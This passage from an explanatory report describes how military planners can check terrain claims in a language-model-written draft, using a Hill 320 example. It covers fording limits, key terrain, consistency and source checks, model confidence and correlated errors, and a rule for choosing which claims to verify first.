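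The Army's figures don't quite agree about the stream. At 1.1 m, it would be too deep for a medium tank without a fording kit, but the thresholds for classifying terrain would make it only "restricted" for an armoured force. A model could quote either source accurately, and its conclusion would depend on which one it used.

Whether vehicles can ford a stream depends on more than its depth. The course table gives maximum bank slopes of 33% for trucks and 50% for tanks, assuming a hard, dry surface. Vehicles leaving the water soak the bank, so it may become too slippery for those that follow. The stream bed also matters a great deal, since gravel can carry vehicles that would sink into mud.

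An elevation grid does not reliably show stream banks. If the ground drops 3 m across a 30 m grid cell, the average slope is 10%, well within the unrestricted range, but the whole drop could be a single vertical bank.

Even a measured depth can mislead, because under the U.S. Marine Corps manual, engineers on a hasty reconnaissance record the depth they find that day as the "normal" depth. A figure in the packet could therefore be a single measurement from the dry season. A fuller form, described in *Part B Ford and Ferry Reconnaissance Reports*, has entries for the width, depth and current at the present water level and at low, mean and high water, with a date or season for each. If the packet contains that form, the reviewer can at least make the comparison with figures for the right season.

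A training accident described by the North Carolina National Guard shows how much a crossing can change after heavy rain. A military truck drove into a hard-surfaced crossing that didn't usually have high water. The creek looked fairly calm, and neither the driver nor the vehicle commander checked its depth or speed. It was more than 2 m deep and flowing at over 2 m/s, and the truck began to float almost immediately. A text-only draft based on the crossing's usual state would have listed it as fordable.

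Local weather alone can't rule out a flash flood, because a storm many kilometres upstream or a damaged dam can cause one. The U.S. Marine Corps manual recommends checking depth and current frequently during and immediately after bad weather.

The map symbol for a ford has spaces for its type, current, seasonal limits, length, width, bottom and depth, and engineers put a question mark in place of any missing value. Writing "Stream: bottom unknown, depth unknown" instead of "The stream is fordable" lets the commander know that somebody needs to go and look.

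The draft also leaves out what the stream does for the defender. The U.S. Army considers an obstacle effective only if somebody can observe it and fire on it, although even an undefended one may force attackers to bunch together. If nobody on Hill 320 can see the ford, the stream will delay an attacker less than its depth suggests. The stream's direction also matters, because a stream across the line of attack helps the defender, while one that runs alongside it can protect the attacker's flank.

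### The northern valley

Claim 12 is that "the valley to the north is a battalion avenue of approach". The draft gives neither an objective nor the valley's direction. If the valley runs east to west, an enemy battalion could drive past Hill 320 without turning towards it.

The draft doesn't give the stream's location either. If the stream crosses the valley and is 0.9 m deep, the battalion's tanks can continue but its supply trucks need a bridge, so claim 12 depends partly on claim 10.

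Whether a valley is wide enough for a battalion also depends on whose battalion it is. In the U.S. Army's sample figures for a Soviet-style force, a battalion attacks in a zone 2 to 3 km wide, with its main attack on an axis 1 to 2 km wide. A valley with 1.5 km of good ground matches the typical battalion corridor and could hold this battalion's main attack, but not its whole zone.

The table lists the facts that a reviewer would need for both claims.

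| Fact | Claim | Does it change with rain or season? | Does a standing map layer hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and current of the stream | 10 | Yes, sometimes within hours | A typical figure at best |
| Material on the stream bed | 10 | A flood can change it | Usually only a reconnaissance report does |
| Slope and surface of the banks | 10 | The surface does | Elevation grids miss short, steep banks |
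| Slope of the valley | 12 | Rarely | Yes |
| Width at the narrowest point | 12 | Yes, if the river floods | Software can calculate it from several layers |
| Soil type | 12 | No | Only where somebody has sampled the soil |
| Soil moisture | 12 | Yes | No |
| Tree spacing and trunk diameter | 12 | Very slowly | Sometimes |
| Load class of bridges | 12 | Floods can lower it | Perhaps, but not their present condition |
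| Mines, rubble and felled trees | 10 and 12 | No, but they can appear overnight | No |
| Vehicles, fording kits and objective | 10 and 12 | No | No |

The reviewer can check the last row against the orders. Today's water level, the softness of the ground and new obstacles are harder to check, because even an excellent map database would not contain them. Somebody has to look at them, or at least estimate them from recent weather and imagery.

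The U.S. Army's manual says that reconnaissance should validate computer-generated products, in a paragraph about the mobility maps that geospatial teams make. Those maps are based on actual terrain data and known vehicle limits. A paragraph that a language model wrote from memory has a much weaker basis, so it needs validation even more.

The U.S. Army's 1994 manual also says that the best terrain analysis is based on reconnaissance. Because time is short, it advises staffs to list what they can't learn from a map and to send patrols to the places that matter most to the mission. In the northern valley, those would probably be the ford, the narrowest point and the weakest bridge.

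### Why key terrain inherits other errors

Staffs judge key terrain from the other four aspects and the mission, so an omission in any of these can make the judgment wrong. In the 1994 manual's example, if a force has only one valid avenue to its objective, the choke points on that avenue will probably be key terrain. If there are several avenues, each choke point matters less. A draft that omits a second road through the hills can therefore exaggerate the importance of a pass, even if its description of the pass is accurate.

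Weather can also change which features are key terrain. The manual's examples include a bridge over an unfordable river. When the stream near Hill 320 is 0.5 m deep, trucks and tanks can cross without the bridge. At 0.9 m the trucks need it, and at 1.1 m so does everyone else without a fording kit. A few days of rain could raise the stream enough to make the bridge key terrain, and the map wouldn't show the change.

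Suppose a battalion has orders to keep the enemy from using the bridge for two days. The draft identifies Hill 320 as key terrain because observers there could direct artillery onto the bridge, so the commander sends a company to hold it. The claim about observation is false, although every other claim in the draft's paragraph is true. The ridge has 10 m trees on it, and by the earlier calculation they hide a 2 m vehicle on the bridge from observers on Hill 320.

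None of the remaining claims gives the company a good reason to be on Hill 320. The woods that could conceal it are beside the road, not on the hill. Nobody has checked whether the hill overlooks the valley. The hill might still be key terrain for another reason, perhaps as a radio site, but the draft doesn't give one.

The ridge may be the better place to hold. It is 1.5 km from the bridge, so an observer at the eastern edge of its trees would probably have a much closer view. According to the U.S. Army's table of identification ranges, a person can tell a tank from a truck with the naked eye at 1.5 km but would need binoculars at 4 km. The draft mentions the ridge only to dismiss it as "low". One false claim has therefore sent the company to the wrong hill and drawn attention away from the ridge.

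**A different mission.** Suppose the ridge is bare and claims 1 to 12 are all true. Hill 320 is key terrain for the battalion that has to deny the enemy the bridge. New orders then send the battalion to secure an airfield 30 km to the west and assign the bridge to another unit. The ground hasn't changed, but holding the hill no longer gives the battalion a marked advantage in its own mission. The hill may still be key terrain for the unit that takes over the bridge.

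A map check or a patrol would confirm every physical fact in the draft but would not reveal this error. The reviewer would find it by comparing the draft with the mission in the latest order. A model that still has the old order in its packet could easily keep recommending Hill 320.

The level of command can likewise change which terrain is key. In an example from the U.S. Army's 1994 manual, a large city may be valuable to a theatre commander as a communications centre, while a division commander may care more about the high ground that dominates the city and see the city as an obstacle. A model that accurately copies key terrain from a higher headquarters' annex into a battalion's plan can therefore still identify the wrong key terrain for the battalion.

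## Errors that can be caught from the text alone

A reviewer can catch some errors without a map by checking whether a claim conflicts with the planning packet, with another claim in the draft, or with simple facts about light and water. For example, a reviewer who has read the latest order can see that a draft recommends Hill 320 for a mission the battalion no longer has. This check takes a few minutes, but it is much better at refuting claims than confirming them.

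### What a passed check is worth

Suppose a draft contains 60 true claims and 40 false ones, and that 95% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones pass a check for internal contradictions. These rates are assumptions, but false claims should often pass because most false statements about a place don't contradict anything else on the page.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 57 | 3 | 60 |
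| False claims | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Share that is true | 67% | 20% | 60% |

Failing the check lowers the chance that a claim is true from 60% to 20%, while passing raises it only to 67%. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US intelligence analysis, defines "likely" as 55 to 80%, so the claim is "likely" both before and after it passes.

Several different checks help more than one only if a false claim that passes one still has a fair chance of failing the next. At the same rates, a claim would have to pass four fully independent checks to be more than 80% likely to be true. In practice, a false claim that is consistent with the rest of the draft will probably pass them all.

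Passing a text-only check is also weaker evidence that a claim is true when the model writes more coherent prose. If 90% of false claims pass, a pass raises the probability that a claim is true from 60% to only 61%.

### Tracing each claim to its source

The reviewer can begin by marking each claim as stated in the packet, inferred from it, or supplied by the model from memory. ODNI similarly requires human analysts to distinguish the information they used from their own assumptions and judgments. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts must state the assumption explicitly and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

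If a claim is marked as stated, the reviewer should open the cited paragraph and compare the wording, including any hedge or date. A model's citation is itself a claim to check, since the paragraph may be weaker than the sentence that cites it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that models were especially error-prone when listing known facts. At that step, 44% of the time, they made the mistakes that experts had anticipated.

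It helps to write down the step that an inferred claim leaves out. For example, "Hill 320 is the highest ground, so it overlooks the bridge" holds only if nothing between the hill and the bridge blocks the view. The U.S. Army's manual on intelligence analysis, *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), calls this a key assumptions check. Analysts list what they have taken for granted, ask why it must be true, and consider what would undermine it. The manual recommends doing this as a group because an analyst "cannot effectively self-check".

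The third mark, "from memory", covers any claim with no visible source. A reviewer can't tell from the text whether the model recalled a ridge from a guidebook or made it up, and so should treat the claim as unconfirmed either way.

Tracing a claim to the packet can show that the claim misquotes it, but not that the packet is right. Tracing can also mislead if the packet includes an earlier model's draft, because a ridge that model invented can then be traced to a numbered paragraph. *ATP 2-33.4* tells analysts to flag circular reporting, in which several reports repeat one piece of information and seem to confirm it. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* describes a US intelligence standard that covers how to cite AI-generated material. A staff that labels model-written paragraphs in its packets would spare the next reviewer this problem.

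### Contradictions

Some combinations of terrain claims are impossible anywhere. The table lists four rules for catching them without a map, along with cases where an apparent contradiction may not be an error.

| Rule | A contradiction it exposes | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| If A has a line of sight to B, B has one to A | The hill overlooks the ford, but the ground hides the hill from the ford | The two claims assume different heights above the ground |
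| Water flows downhill | A stream passes a ford at 306 m and, farther upstream, one at 300 m | A pumped canal, a tidal river, or heights measured on the banks |
| Distances and bearings must close a triangle | Two places are each 3 km from a bridge but 8 km from each other | One figure is a road distance |
| A feature has one height | A summit is at 320 m in one paragraph and 350 m in another | The hill has two summits, or one figure is out of date |

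The visibility rule holds because light can travel along the same line in both directions. If an observer with eyes 2 m above the summit can see a point 2 m above the bridge, a soldier with eyes at that point can see the observer's eyes. The rule covers only what the ground, trees and buildings block, so a sentry behind a camouflage net may still see the road while nobody on the road notices him.

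According to *ATP 2-01.3* (2019), the Army's IPB manual, line-of-sight analysis determines observation, fields of fire, cover and concealment for both sides, so these parts of an OAKOC analysis should agree with each other. A draft contradicts itself if Hill 320 overlooks the whole valley in the observation paragraph but the enemy moves up the valley unseen in the concealment paragraph, unless woods, fog or darkness explain the difference.

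A sketch or some school geometry is enough to check whether the distances and bearings between three places agree. If the bridge is 4 km east of the hill and a village is 3 km north of the bridge, the village must be 5 km from the hill, on a bearing of about 53°. Small differences can come from rounding or from mixing grid north with magnetic north. If the draft puts the village 8 km from the hill in a straight line, at least one distance is wrong whatever the bearings, because the other two sides add up to only 7 km.

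A contradiction doesn't show which of the claims is false, so the reviewer should question all of them, not just the one that is easiest to change. Some errors also produce no contradiction. If the model has placed a hill, a bridge and a village all 300 m too far north, the distances and directions between them are still consistent, and comparing them won't expose the error.

### Omissions and generic sentences

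The reviewer can look for omissions by drawing a grid with the five OAKOC aspects as rows and the two forces as columns, then filling in the ten boxes from the draft. Most failures in the planning benchmark by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues were omissions, and models met 57% of the requirements that experts rated critically important but only 38% of those rated important. A draft will therefore often include the main avenue of approach but leave out a detail such as whether supply trucks can follow the tanks.

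The original Hill 320 paragraph leaves most of the grid empty because it never identifies the two sides. It omits what the enemy can see from the ridge and whether an enemy company could hide in the same woods. *ATP 2-01.3* evaluates key terrain by what happens if either force controls it, so the reviewer should also ask what the enemy would gain by taking Hill 320. According to the manual, key terrain is usually within or behind the defended area in the defence and ahead of friendly positions in the attack. A defensive plan that lists only hills far in front may be right, but it should explain why.

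Comparing the rows of a matrix can expose other gaps. The Army's sample matrix for flat desert lists brigade-sized mobility corridors under avenues of approach. Under obstacles, it lists an above-ground pipeline through the middle of the area, rated severely restrictive. The matrix doesn't show whether or how the corridors get past the pipeline, and a reader can notice this without a map.

The grid can't reveal every omission. A reader will question an empty box, but a box that lists one avenue of approach looks complete even if there is a second road through the hills.

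The reviewer can find generic sentences by replacing the place name with another. "The woods beside the road offer concealment for a company" would read just as well in Poland or Korea. It may be true, but nothing in it suggests that the model had any information about these woods. It needs details such as the season, the depth of the woods and the sensor the company must hide from.

Asking the model for those details can introduce errors. The tests by Truong and colleagues showed that models are more accurate about regions than about exact places, so a model with no further data may replace a vague but true sentence with a precise but false one. The reviewer should therefore ask for a source with each detail and tell the model to write "unknown" where it has none.

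### The checks on a Hill 320 draft

The following variant of the Hill 320 paragraph contains one contradiction and one false claim that fits everything around it.

> Hill 320 provides observation of the bridge, which lies 4 km to the east at 300 m. A bare ridge, also 300 m high, crosses the line of sight 2.5 km from the hill and does not interfere with observation. The stream flows north from the bridge to a ford at 306 m. The woods beside the road offer concealment for a company. The valley to the north is a battalion avenue of approach. Hill 320 is therefore key terrain.

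Suppose the packet gives grid references for the hill and the bridge and puts the height of the bridge deck at 300 m. It mentions a stream under the bridge, woods beside the road and a valley to the north, but no ridge or ford. The actual ground does have a ridge, covered in 10 m trees.

| Claim | Source | Result of the other checks |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is 4 km east of the hill, at 300 m | Height stated; distance and direction calculated from the grid references | Passes |
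| The ridge is bare, 300 m high, and doesn't block the view | None | Passes, although it is false |
| The stream flows north from the bridge to a ford at 306 m | Only the stream is in the packet | Fails, because the water would have to flow uphill |
| The woods can hide a company | Woods stated, the rest inferred | Too generic to judge |
| The valley is a battalion avenue of approach | Valley stated, the rest inferred | Incomplete: no objective, and no indication of whose battalion |
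| Hill 320 is key terrain | Inferred | Depends on the claim about the ridge |

The water under the bridge is lower than the 300 m deck, so it can't flow on to a ford at 306 m. The model may have reversed the stream's direction, used a wrong height, or described a ford on another stream, but the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

Even the line-of-sight calculation doesn't catch the error in the claim about the ridge, because an observer could see over a bare ridge of that height. In reality, trees on the ridge hide a vehicle on the bridge. Only source tracing gives a reason to doubt the claim, because nothing in the packet supports the word "bare".

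Analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in *ATP 2-33.4*, makes that warning harder to overlook. Analysts list every reasonable explanation and look for evidence that refutes each one. The most probable explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it, not necessarily the one with the most evidence for it. Here the reviewer would write "the ridge hides the bridge" beside the draft's claim and look for anything that rules it out. The only evidence against it is the draft's description of the ridge, which has no source, so both possibilities remain open.

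If the model corrects the stream by changing the height of the ford to 294 m, the paragraph no longer contradicts itself. The reviewer, satisfied at having caught a mistake, may then check the ridge less carefully. But the commander would still send a company to a hill from which it can't see the bridge.

### Asking the same model again

The next step is to ask the model about the ridge, and the wording of the question matters. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave models street photographs with a true but imprecise hint, such as "I took this photo near X", and asked for the location. When the image was hard to read, the models mostly repeated the hint, so the typical answer was as far from the truth as the hint was. A text-only model has no image to check a hint against. It is therefore better to ask "What grows on the ridge, and which paragraph of the packet describes it?" than "Please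 confirm that the ridge is bare", which gives the model an answer to repeat.

The reviewer can also put a claim and its opposite to the model in separate chats. If the model accepts both "the ridge hides the bridge" and "the ridge does not hide the bridge", one of its answers must be wrong. If it accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, its answers are consistent and this check will not reveal the error.

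Some systems ask a model the same question many times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, 50 for each question in a run. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Agreement among answers was almost no help in judging whether GPT-4.1, the largest model in the main test, was right. On the science questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed in about three-quarters of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was told to reason step by step. Its majority answer was wrong 28% of the time when agreement was high, compared with 42% overall.

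These were four-option questions, and some of the agreement came from favouring certain positions in the list, which has no equivalent in terrain prose. Ding also notes that some answer keys may be wrong. But *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared several methods for detecting invented content and found that, without outside information, they tracked a model's consistency more closely than its correctness.

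Averaging several answers can reduce the random part of a location error. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025), combining five answers from the same model reduced the mean error to 19.2 km. That may be accurate enough for a historian, but not for an officer who needs to know which side of a ridge a road is on.

Averaging answers does not remove an error they all share. In the Innsbruck test by Abbasi and colleagues, the average of Gemini's 100 answers was 316 m from the monument. If the errors had been purely random, it would have been within a few metres.

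Asking the same question repeatedly is more useful when the answers differ. If five fresh chats give five different heights for a ridge, from 280 to 340 m, the reviewer knows not to rely on any of them.

**Stated confidence.** Asking a model how sure it is works better than its reputation suggests, at least with the best models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 four-option questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They graded the models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one 0.01. Someone who guessed every time and stated 25% would score about 0.19.

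Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so a staff can't assume that a recent model states its confidence well.

The questions most like terrain analysis were about facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Models mostly treated their answers as guesses and stated about 25% confidence. A good model might likewise report low confidence about what grows on an unnamed ridge, but perhaps only when asked directly, and a draft contains dozens of such details that nobody has asked about.

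*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' confidence generally rose with accuracy but didn't fall enough as questions got harder. On one set of estimates with an allowed margin of 20 years, models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time, but they became more overconfident as the margin shrank. Similarly, a model could be suitably confident about which district a hill is in but far too confident about its position to within 300 m. Zhang and Wang asked models whether a photograph was taken within 150 m of a claimed place. When the models accepted a false claim, they stated at least 80% confidence 84% of the time.

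Models also overrate their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models assigned some wrong answers near-zero confidence when the answers came from a user, but up to 60% when they came from the model itself. A reviewer should therefore paste the claim into a new chat and present it as somebody else's.

### Asking a second model

Different models often make the same mistakes, though a second model may still catch some that the first one misses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as a judge also overrated models weaker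 than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right about as often.

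Language models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

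Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

> shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 30% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 16.6%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 14.5%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 20% of false claims, it falls to 9.8%. In this example, a more accurate reviewer therefore helps more than one whose errors are somewhat less correlated with the other model's.

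The two correlations in this example are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. They used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answers. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one type of classifier but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a reviewer from another company is harmless, but a staff shouldn't expect it to help much.

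They also tested the models' written verdicts, after correcting for a tendency to answer "yes". On three sets of claims drawn from reading tests and film reviews, 8 to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. On simple factual statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, the figure was below 3%. Asking about each claim and its opposite exposed 30 to 78% of the shared errors on the three harder sets, but the models were consistently wrong about the rest. All 15 were open models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the strongest current systems may do better.

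A second model's opinion is still useful if the reviewer gives it the right weight. Suppose 60% of the first model's claims are true, and the second model accepts 95% of the true claims and rejects 40% of the false ones. A claim it accepts then has a 70% chance of being true, while a claim it rejects has a 16% chance. If the second model objects that the ridge may be wooded, the reviewer has good reason to find out. If it agrees that the ridge is bare, the reviewer should ask what information it had that the first model lacked. If both worked from the same packet, which doesn't mention the ridge, neither had any evidence about the trees.

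## Choosing which claims to confirm with limited map access

With a little outside information, a reviewer can settle claims that can't be settled by rereading the draft. The reviewer may have twenty minutes with another section's map sheet, a list of place names on a laptop, or one message to a patrol. A draft usually contains more claims than the reviewer can check this way, so the reviewer needs to know which claims each source can help settle and which claim to check first.

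### What each source can settle

| Source | What it can settle about Hill 320 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paper map | Whether the hill, bridge, stream and valley exist; distance and direction from hill to bridge; whether woods stood on the ridge when the map was made | Close calls on height; anything that has changed since |
| Gazetteer (a list of place names with coordinates) with spot heights | The village's name and position; the height of a surveyed summit | All the ground between the listed points |
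| Stored elevation tile | The slope of the valley; the shape of the ridge to within a few metres | Stream depth; short, steep banks; often whether a height is the ground or a treetop |
| Question to the geospatial cell | A computed line of sight; the narrowest point of the valley | Today's water level, mud and new obstacles |
| Report from someone on the ground | Whether the bridge stands; the depth of the stream; the actual view from the hill | Other places and other days |

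A paper map shows positions very accurately. The U.S. Marine Corps expects new officers to plot a grid reference and measure a distance on a map to within 30 m, according to its handout *Location*. That is about ten times more accurate than the models' recall of a monument's position in Innsbruck, so a minute with a ruler is enough to settle whether the bridge is 4 km from the hill.

A gazetteer is most useful for catching a draft that confuses one place with another. If it lists three villages of the same name, the reviewer can check whether the draft describes the right one. Spot heights, which are surveyed heights at single points, can sometimes settle whether one place is visible from another. If the highest point of a bare ridge is 295 m, the ridge can't block a sight line that passes over it at 309 m. If the highest point is 330 m, the reviewer can't tell from that height alone, because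 the line may cross the ridge at a lower spot.

An elevation tile is a file of heights for one block of land. It works offline, but the reviewer needs software to read it. The geospatial cell has better software and people who know the software's limits, but it may take hours to answer. Writing the request takes only a few minutes, so it makes sense to send it before starting on the map.

A soldier on Hill 320 can settle the question of the bridge better than any calculation, but only if the patrol has identified the hill correctly. The U.S. Marine Corps warns that finding your position by matching the landscape to the map is fast but may be inaccurate. Compass bearings to two known features should fix it to within 50 m. To locate a ford that the patrol can see but not reach, the soldier takes bearings to it from two known points and marks where the lines cross on the map. The reviewer should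 therefore ask how the patrol fixed its position, as well as what it saw.

### Drawing a height profile

A height profile is a side view of the ground along a line between two points. For many purposes, the U.S. Marine Corps considers it enough to look at the map's contour lines, which join points of equal height. It teaches the profile for cases that need more precision, such as finding dead space or the areas hidden from an observation post. The method in its handout requires a map, a pencil and a blank sheet of paper. Step 6 below adds a visibility check.

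1. Draw a line on the map from the hill (A) to the bridge (B), and note the grid reference of each.
2. On the blank sheet, draw equally spaced horizontal lines, one for each contour height found along AB. Put the highest at the top, add a spare line at each end, and label them all.
3. Lay the sheet on the map with its top line alongside AB, and fasten it.
4. Wherever a contour crosses or touches AB, drop a perpendicular to the horizontal line for that height and make a mark. Estimate the heights of hilltops and low points that fall between contours.
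5. Join the marks with a smooth curve.
6. Mark the observer's eye above A and the top of the target above B, draw in any trees, and lay a ruler between the two marks. Anything that rises above the ruler's edge blocks the view.
7. Write the map sheet, the scale and both grid references on the profile, so that somebody else can repeat it.

On a 1:50,000 map, the 4 km from Hill 320 to the bridge measures 8 cm. If 1 cm of height on the profile stands for 20 m, the drawing exaggerates heights 25 times. This doesn't affect the answer, because a straight sight line stays straight when all heights are stretched equally. A pencil line half a millimetre thick covers 1 m of height, which is more than the correction for the earth's curvature at this range.

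The contour interval is a much bigger limit. On a map with 20 m contours, a ridge whose highest contour is 300 m could rise to just under 320 m. The sight line passes it at about 309 m, so the map can't show whether the line clears the ridge by up to 9 m or is blocked. The map would be enough if the highest contour were 260 m, because the crest would be below 280 m and even 25 m trees would not reach the line.

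With 5 m contours, the crest would be between 300 and 305 m. If the packet gives the bridge's height correctly, the observer can see a vehicle over bare ground at any crest height in that range, but 10 m trees would hide it. Many topographic maps print woods in green, so a glance at the ridge on the map may be more useful than the profile. Neither would show a hedge or a small bank, so the U.S. Marine Corps suggests walking the line, if possible, and drawing in minor holes and depressions by hand.

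### Which claim to check first

A reviewer can put the checks in order with four rough estimates for each claim. Let p be the chance that the claim is wrong, q the chance that the check would reveal the error, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of the check, in the same unit as L. The check is worth making if

> p × q × L > c

The product p × q × L is the loss that a check prevents on average, and c is the number of minutes the check takes. The reviewer starts with the claim that has the highest p × q × L ÷ c, which is the average loss prevented per minute of checking.

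The values in this table are invented. L and c are in minutes, so L = 600 means a company loses ten hours by digging in on the wrong hill.

| Claim and check | p | q | L | c | p × q × L | Divided by c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An observer can see the bridge over the ridge: profile from a map with 5 m contours and woods | 0.4 | 0.9 | 600 | 15 | 216 | 14.4 |
| The stream is fordable: message asking for the last recorded depth | 0.3 | 0.5 | 900 | 10 | 135 | 13.5 |
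| The village has this name: gazetteer | 0.1 | 1 | 60 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 |

The quickest check ranks last. A reviewer who works from quickest to slowest but has to leave after 20 minutes will have checked only the village and the ford, which prevents an average loss of 141 minutes. Starting with the ridge would have prevented an average loss of 216 minutes. All three checks are worth making if the reviewer has the 27 minutes they take. The ranking can mislead when time is very short. With only 12 minutes, there isn't enough time for the ridge profile, so it is best to check the ford and the village.

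*A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) describes a similar rule from search theory. If an object is hidden in one of several boxes and a search never misses, the searcher should rank the boxes by the probability that each holds the object divided by the time it takes to search, and open the highest first. Terrain claims differ because several can be wrong at once and some errors do more harm than others, so the result supports the ranking only by analogy.

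The ridge and the ford are almost tied, and the ford would come first if p for the ridge were below 0.375. Nobody can estimate p that precisely, so either order is reasonable. The quality of the source matters more. If the only map has 20 m contours and q for the ridge drops to 0.4, the ridge's score falls to 6.4, well below the ford's.

The village name could also move to the top. A p of 0.1 suits a name the model copied from the packet. If the model supplied the name from a grid reference alone, p should be far higher, since the best model in the tests by Truong and colleagues named the right city only 23% of the time. With p = 0.77, the score is 23. L may also be too low. A wrong name could mean that the whole paragraph describes a different valley, and with L = 600 the score is 30 even at the original p. L should therefore include the damage to every other claim that depends on the one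 the reviewer is checking.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a fuller model of when checking AI drafts is worthwhile. In its main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. Checking is then worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The simpler rule gives similar thresholds for Hill 320, where the checks stop being worthwhile when p falls below about 2.8% for the ridge, 2.2% for the ford and 3.3% for the village. A staff would need a long record to know that a model is that reliable. By the formula Lijo uses, about 107 ridge claims in a row would have to pass a thorough check before the staff could be 95% confident that p is below 2.8%.

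Under his model, overestimating p also seems safer than underestimating it. A worker who estimates the error rate at a tenth of its true value loses almost five times as many minutes as one who estimates it at ten times its true value. This holds when errors are common enough to make some checking worthwhile and the worker can choose how long to check. Overestimating every p by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.

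His model assumes that the chance of finding an error keeps rising with time spent looking, which fits terrain poorly. An officer who studies a 20 m contour map for an hour learns no more about a 9 m clearance than one who studies it for fifteen minutes. Raising q usually means finding a better source.

Minutes are also a poor unit for measuring casualties. When lives depend on a claim, L is so large that any useful check passes the threshold, so the rule only determines the order of the checks.

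A claim that passes a check may still be wrong. If the checks never reject a true claim, passing lowers the chance that the ridge claim is wrong from 40% to about 6%. For the ford, the chance falls only from 30% to about 18%, because the recorded depth may be out of date. A patrol that takes an hour and would reveal 95% of errors would still prevent an average loss of about 150 minutes, so it is worth sending even after the reply to the message supports the claim.

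### Recording what stays unconfirmed

Army planners separate facts from assumptions. An assumption stands in for a missing fact and states a condition that must hold for the plan to work. It should be likely to be true, and the staff should need it to continue planning. Many claims in a model's draft aren't needed for planning. For example, if nothing in the plan depends on a village's name, the reviewer can delete the sentence that gives it without checking a map.

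The remaining unconfirmed claims can go into the plan in three forms, and an important one may need all three:

- **Assumption:** "An observer on Hill 320 can see trucks on the bridge. Source: model draft, unconfirmed. If this is wrong, the company moves to the ridge."
- **Information requirement:** "How tall are the trees on the ridge between Hill 320 and the bridge? The commander needs the answer before the company leaves at 1800."
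- **Reconnaissance task:** "By 1600, two scouts go to the summit of Hill 320 and report whether they can see a vehicle on the bridge with binoculars, and how they fixed their position."

Stating an assumption shows the commander what the plan depends on, but getting someone to check it takes an information requirement with an owner and a deadline. The scouts' task is the most specific. They are asked to report what they see, because asking them to "confirm observation from Hill 320" would encourage them to say yes.

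For some claims, the missing fact is about the staff's own force. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* distinguishes priority intelligence requirements from friendly force information requirements, which cover the status of a commander's own troops and support. Judging whether the stream is fordable requires both kinds of information, the depth of the water and the number of trucks with fording kits. The staff would have to get the number of trucks from the maintenance officer rather than a patrol.

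The three-word label "model draft, unconfirmed" also has to stay with the claim when someone copies it. A subordinate headquarters normally treats its higher commander's assumptions as facts, so a view that a division only assumed can reach a battalion as settled.

Assumptions also go out of date. The U.S. Army article recommends that a division's assessments working group check whether planning assumptions still hold, and that staffs keep reassessing their information requirements. Heavy rain would be a sensible trigger for rechecking the ford.

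### Whether people do laborious checks

Knowing which check matters most helps only if the officer does it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested how the effort of checking affects people's reliance on an AI. Across five studies, 731 online workers chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The main measure was how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

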